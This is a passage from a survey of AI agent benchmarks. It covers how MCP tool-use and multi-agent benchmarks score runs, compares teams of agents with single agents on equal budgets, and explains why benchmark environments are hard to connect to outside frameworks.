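Several newer benchmarks offer their tools through MCP:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tools | How it scores a run | Best result at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPMark (2025) | 127 | 5 servers, including GitHub and Notion | A script checks the final state | GPT-5, 52.6% |
| LiveMCPBench (2025) | 95 | 527 on 70 servers | LLM judge | Claude Sonnet 4, 78.9% |
| MCP-AgentBench (2025) | 600 | 188 on 33 servers | LLM judge | Qwen3-235B, 64.7% |
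| ComplexMCP (2026) | 47 | Over 300, about half of them in 7 simulated applications | A program compares states | Gemini 3 Flash, 55.3% |

These results come from earlier generations of models. *OmniaBench* (2026), a newer and broader test by teams from Huawei Cloud and Peking University, suggests that tool use is still difficult. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 58.5 percent of its 644 hardest tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 57.1 percent.

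ComplexMCP, published in May 2026, has the most detailed scoring. One of its applications is a messaging program. To send a message, the agent may have to switch on network acceleration, look up the recipient's ID, lift a block on the contact and obtain permission. Unlike the weather and hotel calls, each step depends on the ones before it.

The software stores the whole simulated world as nested lists of settings and records, and compares it before and after the run. Let T be the number of entries that should change, M the number of those that the agent changed correctly, and M_b the number of entries that it changed but should have left alone. Then

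completion rate = M / T and misbehaving rate = M_b / T

The run succeeds only if the completion rate is 1 and the misbehaving rate is 0. Suppose the message requires four changes. An agent that makes all four but also unblocks the wrong contact has a completion rate of 4/4 = 1 and a misbehaving rate of 1/4 = 0.25, so it fails. Three human volunteers, who called the same tools by hand, succeeded in 93.6 percent of their attempts.

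A random seed determines the contents of this world and when tools fail, so the benchmark can include the faults of real software, such as slow networks and temporary errors, and repeat them across runs.

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives models tasks in copies of real services, such as setting up automatic checks in a GitHub project. Wu and colleagues ran most models four times on each task. GPT-5 succeeded in all four runs on 43 of the 127 tasks, in none on 40, and in some runs but not others on the remaining 44. A single run would therefore be weak evidence of a new system's ability on a third of the tasks. The harness is a plain loop in which the model calls tools until it replies without calling one, and Wu and colleagues leave better agent designs to future work.

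In LiveMCPBench the agent has to search for its tools, because it doesn't see all 527 at once. The harness compares the agent's query with the descriptions of each server and each tool, which gives two similarity values, and ranks the tools by

score = (s_server × s_tool) × max(s_server, s_tool)

The formula ranks a tool with one strong match above a tool with two moderate ones. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.54 × 0.9 ≈ 0.49, while 0.75 for both gives 0.5625 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42. The agent sees the five highest-scoring tools. Mo and colleagues trace nearly half of all failures to errors in finding tools, so search is a large part of what the benchmark measures. Their judge agreed with people in about 80 percent of cases, so small differences in benchmark scores mean little.

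*MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes only servers that keep no state between calls, because resetting the others would have been too complicated. Its 600 questions fall into six equal groups, depending on whether the answer needs one server or several, and one call, parallel calls or a sequence of calls. Several models answered all the questions twice, once with the ReAct method and once with native tool calling. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and each call as text, and the harness extracts the call. In native tool calling, the model provider's interface returns the call in a structured form.

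On questions that needed parallel calls to several servers, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 27 percent correctly with ReAct and 53 percent with native calling. o3-mini did better with ReAct, at 50 percent, than with native calling, at 33 percent. For each model, only the software connecting the model to the tools differed between the two runs.

Some benchmarks also compare the agent's tool calls with a reference list. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took the reference calls for *MCPEval* from GPT-4.1. They found that o3 matched these calls poorly, although an LLM judge rated its finished work the most complete, and they suggest that o3 simply worked differently. A team of agents would have the same problem, since an agent that rereads a record to check it makes a call that isn't in the reference list.

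### When every tool is on the table

Many benchmarks, including τ-bench, give the agent only the tools of the domain it is working in. But the next request to a general assistant could be about a flight or a bug. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines 496 tasks from seven benchmarks, including τ²-bench, into General AgentBench. Each benchmark runs as an MCP server, and the agent gets the tools of all seven for every task.

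All ten models scored lower on average with a long list of tools than with only the relevant ones, losing between 7 and 31 percent of their original score. GPT-5 dropped from 60 to 32 percent on the τ²-bench tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost the least. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

Some scores on search tasks improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 16.2 to 23.1 percent on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, and other models also gained. The agents had found tools from other benchmarks that worked better than a plain web search. In one case, an agent looking for a language model queried the catalogue of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and got details that were hard to find by web search.

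The overall drop is a reason to divide tools among specialists. A coordinator could pass a flight request to an agent that has only the airline tools, which would restore the easier conditions. But dividing the tools could also lose the gains on search tasks, because a search specialist without the Hugging Face tools couldn't have found the better route. Li, Ming and colleagues tested only single agents, so their results don't show which effect would be larger in a team.

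### A team at the returns desk

Three agents could handle Aarav's return in LangGraph. One talks to the customer, a second checks each proposed action against the shop's rules, and a third has the only tools that change the database. This team is easier to set up than the one for the Linux tasks in *AgentBench*, where the worker and the checker shared one shell. For Aarav's return, reading an order and filing a return are separate functions, so the developer can leave the filing function off the checker's list of tools.

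MCP servers make it even easier to test a multi-agent team. In MCPMark, the team could connect to the servers, keep its own schedule and memory, and work until it was done. As with the Linux tasks, the scorer would still work, but the score wouldn't be comparable with published ones, so the developer would need to run a single agent in the same framework as a baseline.

The tasks give a team of agents little work to divide. In τ-bench, one agent can see the rules, the order and the whole conversation, and it has every tool on the company's side. Using three agents splits up information that one agent would have had, so they have to pass it back and forth. The telecom tasks split the tools between the agent and the customer, but the benchmark simulates the customer, so the framework still controls only one side.

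MCPMark's tasks took an average of 17.4 tool calls over 16.2 turns, so the models made little more than one call per turn, either because the tasks required it or because the models worked that way. MCP-AgentBench has 200 questions that call for parallel work, but its score counts correct answers without measuring time.

A team could save money in ComplexMCP by dividing the tools among its agents. The descriptions of the 300 tools take up about 30,000 tokens, and the harness sends them to the model at every step. With an average of 12 model calls per task, they add up to 360,000 tokens. If three specialists each had a third of the tools and the team still made 12 calls in total, the descriptions would take up 120,000. Messages between the agents and any extra calls would use up part of the saving. Li, Yang and colleagues record token use, but a success counts the same however many tokens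 it takes.

A failed run is also hard to explain. If the database shows a return for the charger and the bookshelf but not the helmet, the first agent may have failed to mention the helmet, the second may have rejected it under the rules, or the third may have left it out of the call. ComplexMCP's two rates would show that an entry was missing or wrong, but not which agent was responsible. As with the Linux tasks, the developer needs the framework's own trace to identify the agent.

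### Does tool use test the framework at all?

Orogat and colleagues included StableToolBench in MAFBench, their suite for comparing frameworks, but reported no scores for it. To make the comparison fair, they gave every framework the same limited set of relevant tools, chosen in advance for each request. They argue that current frameworks leave tool calls entirely to the model, so the results would depend mainly on the model and its provider's limits, such as OpenAI's maximum of 128 tools. They postponed this part of the comparison until frameworks have explicit mechanisms for managing tools.

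This is convincing for the step they describe. If LangGraph and CrewAI pass the same ten tool descriptions to the same model, and the model picks one, neither framework has contributed much. But that set-up leaves out the search for tools, which the software around a model can handle. LiveMCPBench leaves this search to the harness, and it causes nearly half of the failures there. A framework with a better search might score higher with the same model.

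Orogat and colleagues' own classification of frameworks also suggests the opposite, because in it the graph or the roles limit each agent's access to tools. The model may choose among the tools it is given, but the developer uses the framework to decide which tools each agent gets.

Three matters in particular belong to the framework, at least in part:

- **Permissions.** General AgentBench shows that the set of tools on offer can change a model's score considerably, in both directions.
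- **Parallel calls.** A model can ask for two calls at once, but other software has to run them, wait for both and return the results in a usable form. The large differences in MCP-AgentBench arose in this layer, although Guo and colleagues compared ways of calling tools and not frameworks.
- **Error handling.** Li, Yang and colleagues observed that GPT-5.1 often gave up politely after an error. A graph with an edge from every failed call back to a second attempt would continue anyway. Similarly, the malformed calls that distorted τ-bench's scores are something a framework could catch and send back for correction.

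This evidence shows that the software around the model affects tool use. It doesn't show that LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI differ, and they may well not with default settings, one agent and a short list of tools. Orogat and colleagues were probably right not to publish a ranking from StableToolBench, where tool calls change nothing, so careless calls can do no damage.

ComplexMCP would be a better benchmark for finding differences. A developer could run two teams with the same model and seeds, one in which every agent may change the simulated world and one in which only one agent may do so, after a check. If the restriction helps, the misbehaving rate should fall without a matching fall in the completion rate. Repeating the test with and without automatic retries would show how much error handling contributes.

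## Benchmarks made for multi-agent systems

Most of the tasks described so far give a team little work to divide. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how common this is in 50 tasks from each of three general agent benchmarks. In GAIA (questions for general assistants) and SWE-bench Verified (programming problems from real projects), 98 percent of the sampled tasks were a single or mostly serial line of work. In Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks), the figure was 74 percent, and only 22 percent clearly had branches of work that depended on each other.

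Benchmarks made for several agents do better on this point, but many include their own software for organizing the agents, which already does the job of an outside framework.

### MultiAgentBench and its engine

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, cover six domains and run them all on an engine called MARBLE. Agents share a goal in the first four domains and have conflicting goals in the last two. These are the highest scores among the five models tested, out of 100:

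| Domain | What the agents do | Highest task score | Highest coordination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Write a research proposal together | GPT-4o-mini, 84.1 | Llama 3.3 70B, 72.0 |
| Minecraft | Build a structure | GPT-4o-mini, 33.6 | Llama 3.1 70B, 75.0 |
| Database | Five agents each check one possible cause of a fault | Llama 3.1 70B, 53.0 | GPT-3.5, 60.9 |
| Coding | Develop software | GPT-4o-mini, 65.1 | GPT-3.5, 76.2 |
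| Bargaining | Negotiate over shared resources | GPT-4o-mini, 74.5 | GPT-4o-mini, 74.2 |
| Werewolf | Find or protect the werewolves | Llama 3.3 70B, 36.3 | Llama 3.3 70B, 76.3 |

MARBLE represents a team as a graph. Each edge is a triple (aᵢ, r, aⱼ), such as "agent 1 supervises agent 2", and only agents with such a relationship can communicate. Planners assign the work and actors carry it out. There are four topologies:

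- **Star:** one planner assigns work to all the actors and collects their results.
- **Tree:** a top planner delegates to other planners, who direct the actors.
- **Graph:** the actors talk to each other directly and plan at the same time.
- **Chain:** each actor passes its decision to the next.

The task score measures the final result, using rules in four domains and an LLM judge in research and bargaining. The coordination score is the average of two ratings from an LLM judge, one for the agents' communication and one for their planning.

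Zhu and colleagues call the coordination score a good indicator of the task score. Their results give little support for this, because the same model had the highest score on both in only two of the six domains. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the best coordination score and the worst task score, 0.21. A judge can approve of how agents work together even when they achieve almost nothing, as with the friendly conversations in SOTOPIA.

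### When dividing the work lowers the score

MultiAgentBench also tracks progress through milestones. A language model follows the run and notes when the team reaches a milestone and which agents contributed. If a task has M milestones and agent j contributed to nⱼ of them, the progress score for N agents is

KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M)

Suppose a task has ten milestones. An agent working alone reaches six and scores 6/10 = 0.6. Three agents divide the work and reach three each, nine in total, but score only 9/(3 × 10) = 0.3. A team that divides the work can't get full marks, because that would require every agent to contribute to every milestone.

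The KPI formula makes one of the benchmark's best-known results hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues ran research tasks with 1, 3, 5 and 7 agents and found that the KPI fell as the team grew. They attribute the fall to more complex collaboration, but the formula could produce it even if the agents worked together perfectly. The task score rose slightly from one agent to three. The coordination score rose much more, but a lone agent starts at a disadvantage because a run without any communication gets zero for communication.

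The comparisons of topologies and planning methods are closer to what a framework developer needs. In the research tasks, the graph topology had the best results and used the fewest tokens, with the star close behind on task score. The tree did worst and used many tokens. Zhu and colleagues also tried a planner that records a predicted outcome, compares it with the actual one, and uses the difference in its next plan, which improved milestone achievement by 3 percent. Letting a group of agents discuss the plan gave the worst results on every measure. These results all come from one domain and from models that are now old, so the order could easily be different today.

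### Why MARBLE leaves no room for another framework

MARBLE is a multi-agent framework. It creates agents from a configuration file, stores their memories, prompts the planners, delivers messages and runs the environment. To test a LangGraph team of a planner, a worker and a checker, a developer would have to redefine the three agents in MARBLE's format and choose one of its four topologies. MARBLE's edges specify who may talk to whom, but LangGraph's can also include a condition, such as returning the work only after a failed check. The rebuilt team would only roughly match the original, and its score would reflect MARBLE's scheduling and memory.

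The library MASEval lets agents from any framework run the MultiAgentBench tasks, although it relies on a copy of MARBLE with bug fixes and its Minecraft tasks are untested.

### AgentsNet and the four-agent ring

Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, remove almost everything except coordination. They took five classic problems from distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together. Each agent is a node in a network and can message only its neighbors. The table gives the percentage of networks, of 4 to 16 agents, that three of the models solved:

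| Problem | What the agents must do | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All choose the same value, 0 or 1 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Leader election | Choose exactly one leader | 89 | 96 | 86 |
| Matching | Form pairs, leaving no two neighbors both unpaired | 75 | 55 | 12 |
| Vertex cover | Choose coordinators so that every connection has one at an end, with none to spare | 73 | 40 | 22 |
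| Coloring | Join groups so that no two neighbors share one | 62 | 58 | 5 |

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev form a ring in that order, so Ana can message Ben and Dev but not Cleo. In the coloring problem, the number of groups is one more than the largest number of neighbors any agent has. Each agent here has two neighbors, so there are three groups. A network of four agents gets four rounds of messages. In each round, all agents write at the same time, and none sees the others' messages until the next round.

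If all four agents announce Group 1, they clash, and they clash again if they all react by moving to Group 2. They need a rule that treats them differently, such as alphabetical order. Each agent waits for any neighbors with earlier names to choose, then takes the lowest-numbered group that none of those neighbors is in.

1. Ana proposes the rule and takes Group 1.
2. Ben takes Group 2 and passes the rule on to Cleo.
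3. Cleo has heard that Ben is in Group 2 and takes Group 1.
4. Dev has heard that both neighbors, Ana and Cleo, are in Group 1, and takes Group 2.

The network is solved. If Dev had chosen Group 1 instead, two of the four connections would join agents in the same group, and the run would count as a failure. Half credit would be too generous, since random choices satisfy each connection two times out of three. Only 18 of the 81 possible combinations solve the whole ring, so random choices solve it 22 percent of the time.

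Anyone who could see the whole ring would solve the task immediately. It needs no tools or special knowledge, so a failure usually means that the agents didn't agree on a method in time or misunderstood each other. Grötschla and colleagues observed both problems. In one matching problem, two agents, Kyle and Dorothy, each told the other that they were pairing up with someone else. Both plans fell through, but neither agent wrote again, and both finished unpaired although they were neighbors.

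Larger networks are much harder. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved almost none of the problems with 100 agents. *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* (Yang, Wang and colleagues) reports a similar sharp drop on a task where each agent holds part of a list and the group must sort it.

AgentsNet is therefore a good test of whether agents can coordinate, but it can't show whether using several agents was a good idea, because no agent can see the full network by design. It also fixes much of what a framework would control. Its software delivers the messages and counts the rounds, and the network is the topology. As in SocialGym, a team in AutoGen would have to give up its group chat and shared memory. The benchmark is more useful for comparing topologies, which is how *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) uses it.

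### MACS and a trip to Rochester

Agents at a company usually know different things because they have different tools, not because the connections between them have been cut. *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das et al., 2024) builds its benchmark, MACS, around these differences in tools, with 30 scenarios each for travel planning, mortgages and software development.

In one scenario, Gregory wants a return flight from Denver to Rochester, Minnesota, a hotel for the week, and an estimate of the total cost to compare with a $2,500 budget. A supervisor passes these jobs to a flight agent, a hotel agent and a budget agent, each with its own tools. One language model plays Gregory and another simulates the results of the tool calls. An LLM judge then checks a list of statements about the run, covering both what Gregory learned (for example, that the flight is booked) and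 steps he couldn't see (for example, that an agent searched for flights before booking one). The run succeeds only if every statement is true.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every role, Shu and colleagues compared a team with a single agent that had all the tools:

| Domain | Team's success rate | Single agent's success rate | Average wait per turn, team | Average wait per turn, single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
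| Travel | 90% | 60% | 31 s | 14 s |
| Mortgages | 90% | 80% | 24 s | 9 s |
| Software | 90% | 53% | 169 s | 53 s |

The single agent more often chose the wrong tool or invented details of a call, which fits the drop General AgentBench found with long lists of tools. But this isn't a fair test of teamwork, because Shu and colleagues didn't give both sides the same number of tokens, and they wrote the statements for a team and then reworded them for the single agent. The difference in the mortgage domain is also only three scenarios.

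MACS can detect differences in the software around the model. When the supervisor could refer to a block of code by a label instead of writing it out again, the success rate in software development rose from 73 to 90 percent. A widely used open-source framework also did much worse than Shu and colleagues' own system.

A developer could recreate the agents in CrewAI from the published profiles and tools. But some of the statements assume a particular team, for example that the code agent delivers its work to the software agent, so a team with one agent for both jobs could write perfect code and still fail.

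### Gaia2: a phone that doesn't wait

In MACS, nothing changes unless an agent or the user acts. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated phone on which messages arrive while the agent is working, and the clock keeps running while the model generates its output. The phone has 12 apps and 101 tools and runs on a platform called Agents Research Environments (ARE).

In one task, the user wants the agent to ask colleagues who should order a cab, and to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. An agent that thinks for too long misses the deadline. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42.1 percent, but scored zero on timed tasks like this one. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the model's thinking time, it scored 34.4 percent on those tasks.

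The benchmark scores a run by checking every state-changing action against a reference list. The agent can read without a penalty, so a checker that rereads the calendar doesn't lower the score, unlike in MCPEval.

One part of the benchmark, Agent2Agent, replaces apps with agents. For example, the main agent can't open the calendar and has to ask a calendar agent instead. *ARE* (2025) defines r as the share of apps replaced, and by default r = 1, so all of them are replaced.

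At best, this split helped only the weakest models. Llama 4 Maverick scored 9.2 percent on Agent2Agent and averaged 7.3 percent on the five core parts of the benchmark. Claude 4 Sonnet scored lower on Agent2Agent than on the core parts (27.9 percent compared with 37.6), as did GPT-5 (17.9 compared with 48.2). The comparison is rough because Agent2Agent uses only a sample of the scenarios.

Scores depend on the app agents as well as the main agent. In a separate test, an all-Maverick team scored 8.5 percent and an all-Sonnet team scored 29.3 percent. The two mixed teams scored 16.2 and 18.3 percent, but the paper's text and table differ on which team got which score.

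Gaia2 is easier to use with an outside framework than MultiAgentBench. Froger and colleagues used a simple loop with one tool call per step, and they say developers can easily replace it. Some timed tasks need several actions at once, which that loop can't perform but a framework with parallel agents might. In Gaia2's Agent2Agent setting, however, the benchmark fixes the division of work, with one agent per app. Each of these agents acts only when the main agent calls it, so the calendar agent can't warn the cab agent that a meeting has moved.

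### Newer benchmarks: enforced roles or no roles

Several benchmarks from 2026 address specific weaknesses of earlier ones. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the operating system to limit what each agent can do. The Linux tasks in *AgentBench* left those limits to the adapter. In *TeamBench*, the planner reads the full requirements, the executor edits the files and the verifier approves the result, and no agent can do all three.

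*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of identifying which agents contributed. It sets 100 long tasks in an online role-playing world, traces which actions led to later ones, and calculates the share of the team's actions that helped produce the result. Unlike the KPI in MultiAgentBench, this measure doesn't penalize agents for working on different things.

*MASBench* (2026) gives each agent only part of the information in reasoning, scheduling and game tasks. It reports communication overhead along with performance and doesn't use an LLM judge.

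MAC-Bench, from November 2026, gives a framework the most freedom because it specifies no roles, messages or workflow. The system receives a task description, a prepared environment and a list of permitted operations, and programs then check the final state of the environment. To make the tasks require coordination, Chen and colleagues recombined patterns of dependent work from existing tasks. Each of the 48 tasks has three to ten substantial branches. In one, the dates in a booking system must match those in the volunteers' calendars. A team of agents divided this work and left the dates inconsistent for six of the 20 volunteers.

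MAC-Bench could test a team of LangGraph agents as a complete system, including the team's own scheduling and memory. Unlike MACS, it also compares the team with a single agent that has the same token limit.

### One agent with the same budget

A team of five agents usually makes more model calls than one agent, so if the team does better, the reason may be the teamwork or the extra computation. Giving the single agent the same amount of computation controls for this. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds that many comparisons use isolated reasoning problems, which don't test the supposed strengths of teams, such as working in parallel.

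Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect little from a team on such problems. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Passing information through messages can lose some of it but can't add any. This is correct, but it concerns what an ideal reader could work out, and a real model may overlook a fact in a long text that a colleague's summary would have pointed out. The argument also doesn't apply when no single agent has all the information, as in AgentsNet.

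Tran and Kiela then tested four models on questions that require several facts in a row. Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens, which the agents in a team had to share. These are the average percentages of correct answers for a single agent and three of the five team designs:

| Thinking tokens | One agent | Agents in sequence | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
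| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

The single agent came first at every token limit except the lowest, where Tran and Kiela say that no system could reason usefully. But with 10,000 tokens, it led two of the team designs by less than one point, so the paper's title is a little too strong. The results are better evidence that teams don't help on these questions than that they do harm. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate was often the best method on the harder set of questions. The token counts for the Gemini models are only approximate.

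The sequential agents sometimes answered correctly when the single agent did not. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this happened on 72 of the harder questions, and the reverse happened on 124. Tran and Kiela also tested both on altered text. The sequential agents did better when 70 percent of the text was hidden or replaced with random words, but not when irrelevant sentences were added.

These questions involve no tools and no environment. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team structure on six agent benchmarks. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and computation. Relative to a single agent, the teams' results ranged from a gain of 80.8 percent to a loss of 70.0 percent. The largest gain would raise a success rate of 30 percent to about 54 percent.

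The gain came when a central agent coordinated the others on financial analysis, which divides into separate parts. The loss came when agents worked independently on a planning task where each step depends on the one before. Every team structure did at least 39 percent worse than a single agent on that task. Adding agents also tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time.

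Kim, Gu and colleagues' statistical model correctly predicted the best structure for 87 percent of the combinations not used to fit it, but it explained only 37 percent of the variation in performance. The model is therefore more useful for choosing between a team and a single agent than for predicting a score. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) explains theoretically why adding agents can worsen performance on a fixed budget. The agents have to compress their reasoning into short messages, and each further layer of agents loses more of it.

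TeamBench shows how a scoring rule can create an advantage for teams. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalyzes the benchmark's published runs, in which teams passed 35.4 percent of the tasks and single agents with full information passed 15.9 percent. Many single agents had failed only because they didn't write the verifier's formal approval. Without that requirement, teams passed 36.0 percent and single agents 31.1 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Teams and single agents also had unequal budgets, so the remaining difference may not come from teamwork.

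In MAC-Bench, every system had the same limit of 5, 10 or 15 million tokens, depending on the task:

| System | Average progress, GPT-6 Luna | Average progress, DeepSeek-Flash | Tasks fully solved, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 17.7% | 21.9% | 2 and 3 |
| Meta-Team | 22.6% | 23.9% | 3 and 2 |
| Superagent | 9.7% | 7.7% | 1 and 0 |
| Magentic-One | 6.5% | 7.6% | 0 and 0 |
| AOrchestra | 5.4% | 6.0% | 0 and 0 |

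With DeepSeek-Flash, three of the four multi-agent systems made less than half as much progress as the single agent on tasks designed to need coordination. Meta-Team did slightly better than the single agent, but it had adapted to a separate set of practice tasks beforehand. Chen and colleagues ran each task once per system and model, so small differences mean little. They also turned off the models' extended thinking, and the systems might solve far more tasks with stronger settings. Still, the gap between Meta-Team and AOrchestra is large even though both used the same models, so a benchmark that lets each system organize itself can evidently separate good designs from bad ones.

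Whether two budgets are equal also depends on which tokens are counted. Suppose three agents each read the same 100,000-token document. MAC-Bench counts everything the models read and write, so the team uses 300,000 tokens on reading, while a single agent would use 100,000. Tran and Kiela count only thinking tokens, so the reading adds nothing to either total. Neither method accounts for the time a team saves when its agents work in parallel, which may be the main reason a developer wanted several agents.

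## Why built-in environments are hard to reuse

A benchmark's environment usually depends on the benchmark's own software, so a developer who wants only the environment has to change much of that software too. Programmers call this coupling, which means that changing one part forces a change in the other. MAC-Bench is one of the few benchmarks that give a framework a prepared environment and leave the rest to the framework.

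Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues (2026) count over 300 agent benchmarks in *CUBE*, and in March they expected the number to double by the end of the year. They say many of these benchmarks remain largely unknown because they are too difficult to set up.

### Four benchmarks and what they run on

Lacoste and colleagues compare four popular benchmarks to show that their infrastructure has little in common. Two run on virtual machines, which simulate a complete computer. Containers are lighter because they share the host's operating system.

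| | WebArena | SWE-bench | OSWorld | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Private copies of websites, such as GitLab and a Reddit clone | A software project and its development tools | A full Ubuntu or Windows desktop | The live internet and a set of documents |
| Hosting | A virtual machine that many tasks share | One container per task | A virtual machine with a saved snapshot for each task | Files to download |
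| Actions | Basic browser commands, which researchers usually replace | Shell commands | Mouse and keyboard actions at screen coordinates | None supplied |
| Limit on scale | Slow resets | Heavy disk use | 20 GB or more of memory per agent | Search quotas and model costs |
| Effort to connect an agent | High | Moderate | Moderate | High |

Connecting an agent to GAIA takes a lot of work because the benchmark comes with almost no infrastructure, and the developer has to build the search tool, the document reader and everything else. Two teams that report GAIA scores may therefore have given their agents quite different tools.

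### Hosting and reset

A team using LangGraph must connect to WebArena's websites before it can run anything there. The sites use specific network ports by default, and large computing clusters often block those ports, so someone has to reconfigure each installation.

The environment also has to be reset between tasks. Suppose one task is to close an issue in the GitLab copy and another is to count the open issues. If both use the same site without a reset, closing the issue first changes the correct answer to the second task. Resets are slow, so WebArena recommends running its tasks one after another. A framework that could work on 20 tasks at once then has to do them one at a time, unless the developer pays for more virtual machines.

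OSWorld restores a snapshot before each task, which isolates the tasks but takes memory. Ten parallel attempts need at least 200 GB. Giving each agent in a team of three its own desktop would raise that to at least 600 GB, and the agents would no longer see each other's work.

Some environments also need software that the developer's machine can't run. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, moved more than 80 benchmarks to Harbor, which runs agents and tasks in isolated containers. SpreadsheetBench relied on a Windows-only way of controlling Excel, so they had to use LibreOffice instead. CyberGym, a set of 1,507 security tasks, needs about 10 terabytes of container images, so they checked its reference solutions on only ten tasks.

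The way a system hosts environments can determine which benchmarks it can use. Harbor, for example, uses one container per task. Lacoste and colleagues observed in March that Harbor doesn't manage services shared between tasks, and that its catalog lacked WebArena and OSWorld. By September, Shi and colleagues listed an adapter for OSWorld but still none for WebArena, and they hadn't evaluated any models with the OSWorld adapter.

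### Actions and turns

An OSWorld agent clicks at a position on the screen. If a framework's agents normally call named tools, the developer has to add a component that finds the right button in a screenshot. The score then depends partly on that component, just as the household robots' scores depended partly on their perception programs.

The interaction loop causes more trouble. In the Linux tasks of *AgentBench*, for example, the planner, worker and checker had to stop after every command. The Gym interface similarly makes agents wait for slow tools. If a web search takes three seconds, three agents searching at the same time need only three seconds, but a loop that waits for each result before accepting the next action makes them take nine.

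Even a step limit can mean different things in different frameworks. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks in several frameworks and had to convert the limits, because some frameworks count a tool call and its result as one step and others as two. A limit of ten steps would allow ten tool calls in one framework and five in another.

The loop may also perform functions that go unnoticed until it is removed. Gaia2 simulates a phone and depends on events such as messages that arrive while the agent works. Shi and colleagues found that their adapter never triggered the events the scorer was waiting for in the four Gaia2 tasks that reached human review, so every attempt ran out of time, whatever the agent did.

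This adapter had passed its checks. All 800 reference solutions worked, and the comparison with the original benchmark used 100 tasks. But that comparison ran Gaia2's own default agent, while the later evaluation used outside harnesses such as Claude Code. A test with the original agent can easily miss a fault that affects only the outside systems an adapter is meant to support.

### Model providers and logs

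Emde and colleagues observe that many evaluation programs depend on one provider's software library or cloud platform throughout their code. A team without access to that provider has to rewrite much more than the code that runs its agents.

Suppose a customer-service benchmark calls one company's models directly for the agent, the simulated customer and the LLM judge. A developer who replaces the agent with a CrewAI team still needs an account with that company for the other two. Switching them to another provider removes that requirement but changes the test, because the new simulated customer may be easier to satisfy and the new judge more lenient. MASEval therefore lets developers replace the model connection for simulators and judges, while agents keep the connection their own framework provides.

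Logging has the same problem. According to Emde and colleagues, the evaluation software behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) works only with one commercial logging service and handles only single agents. They also say that Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, has no built-in way to represent several agents working together, so logging each agent separately takes extra work. Emde and colleagues are describing products that compete with their own, but the descriptions also fit the benchmarks discussed earlier, whose logs rarely show which agent did what.

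Missing records can also lower a score. If an adapter passes only the team's final replies to the judge in MACS, the judge has no evidence of the hidden steps it has to check, and a correct run can fail.

### Scorers that read the inside of the world

In *AgentBench*, the checking scripts can inspect the Linux machine after any system has used it. Other scorers are harder to separate from the benchmark's built-in environment. For example, if a developer replaces ComplexMCP's messaging program, the scorer will have no before-and-after records to compare, even if the agents send the right message.

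Some scorers also depend on the original harness. The harness for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, adds standard imports to each solution before running it, so the same solution could crash in a harness that doesn't. Shi and colleagues also found a task in SWE-bench Pro whose tests check for exact labels and log messages that aren't in the instructions, so a correct program fails unless it uses the same wording.

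Running the reference solutions is a good way to find such problems, because they should always pass. In SWE-bench Pro, only 97 percent did. In GSO, where agents have to make programs faster, only 89 of 102 passed, because small variations in timing affect the result.

### 120 adapters or 26

Lacoste and colleagues call the cost of all this the "integration tax". If a team wants to test 6 frameworks on 20 benchmarks and connects each pair separately, it needs

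6 × 20 = 120 adapters.

With a common interface, each framework and each benchmark needs only one:

6 + 20 = 26 adapters.

A seventh framework would add 20 adapters in the first case and one in the second.

The saving depends on everyone using the same interface. Several competing platforms already have their own, and Lacoste and colleagues propose CUBE as a common standard to replace them. If three interfaces each had to cover all the frameworks and benchmarks, the total would be 3 × 26 = 78, which is still fewer than 120 but a much smaller saving.

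The adapters also differ greatly in difficulty, and they need to be reviewed once they are written. Each Harbor adapter went through an automatic check, a review by one to three trained people, and a final approval. Reviewers and contributors wrote over 10,000 comments on the adapters, roughly 125 per benchmark.

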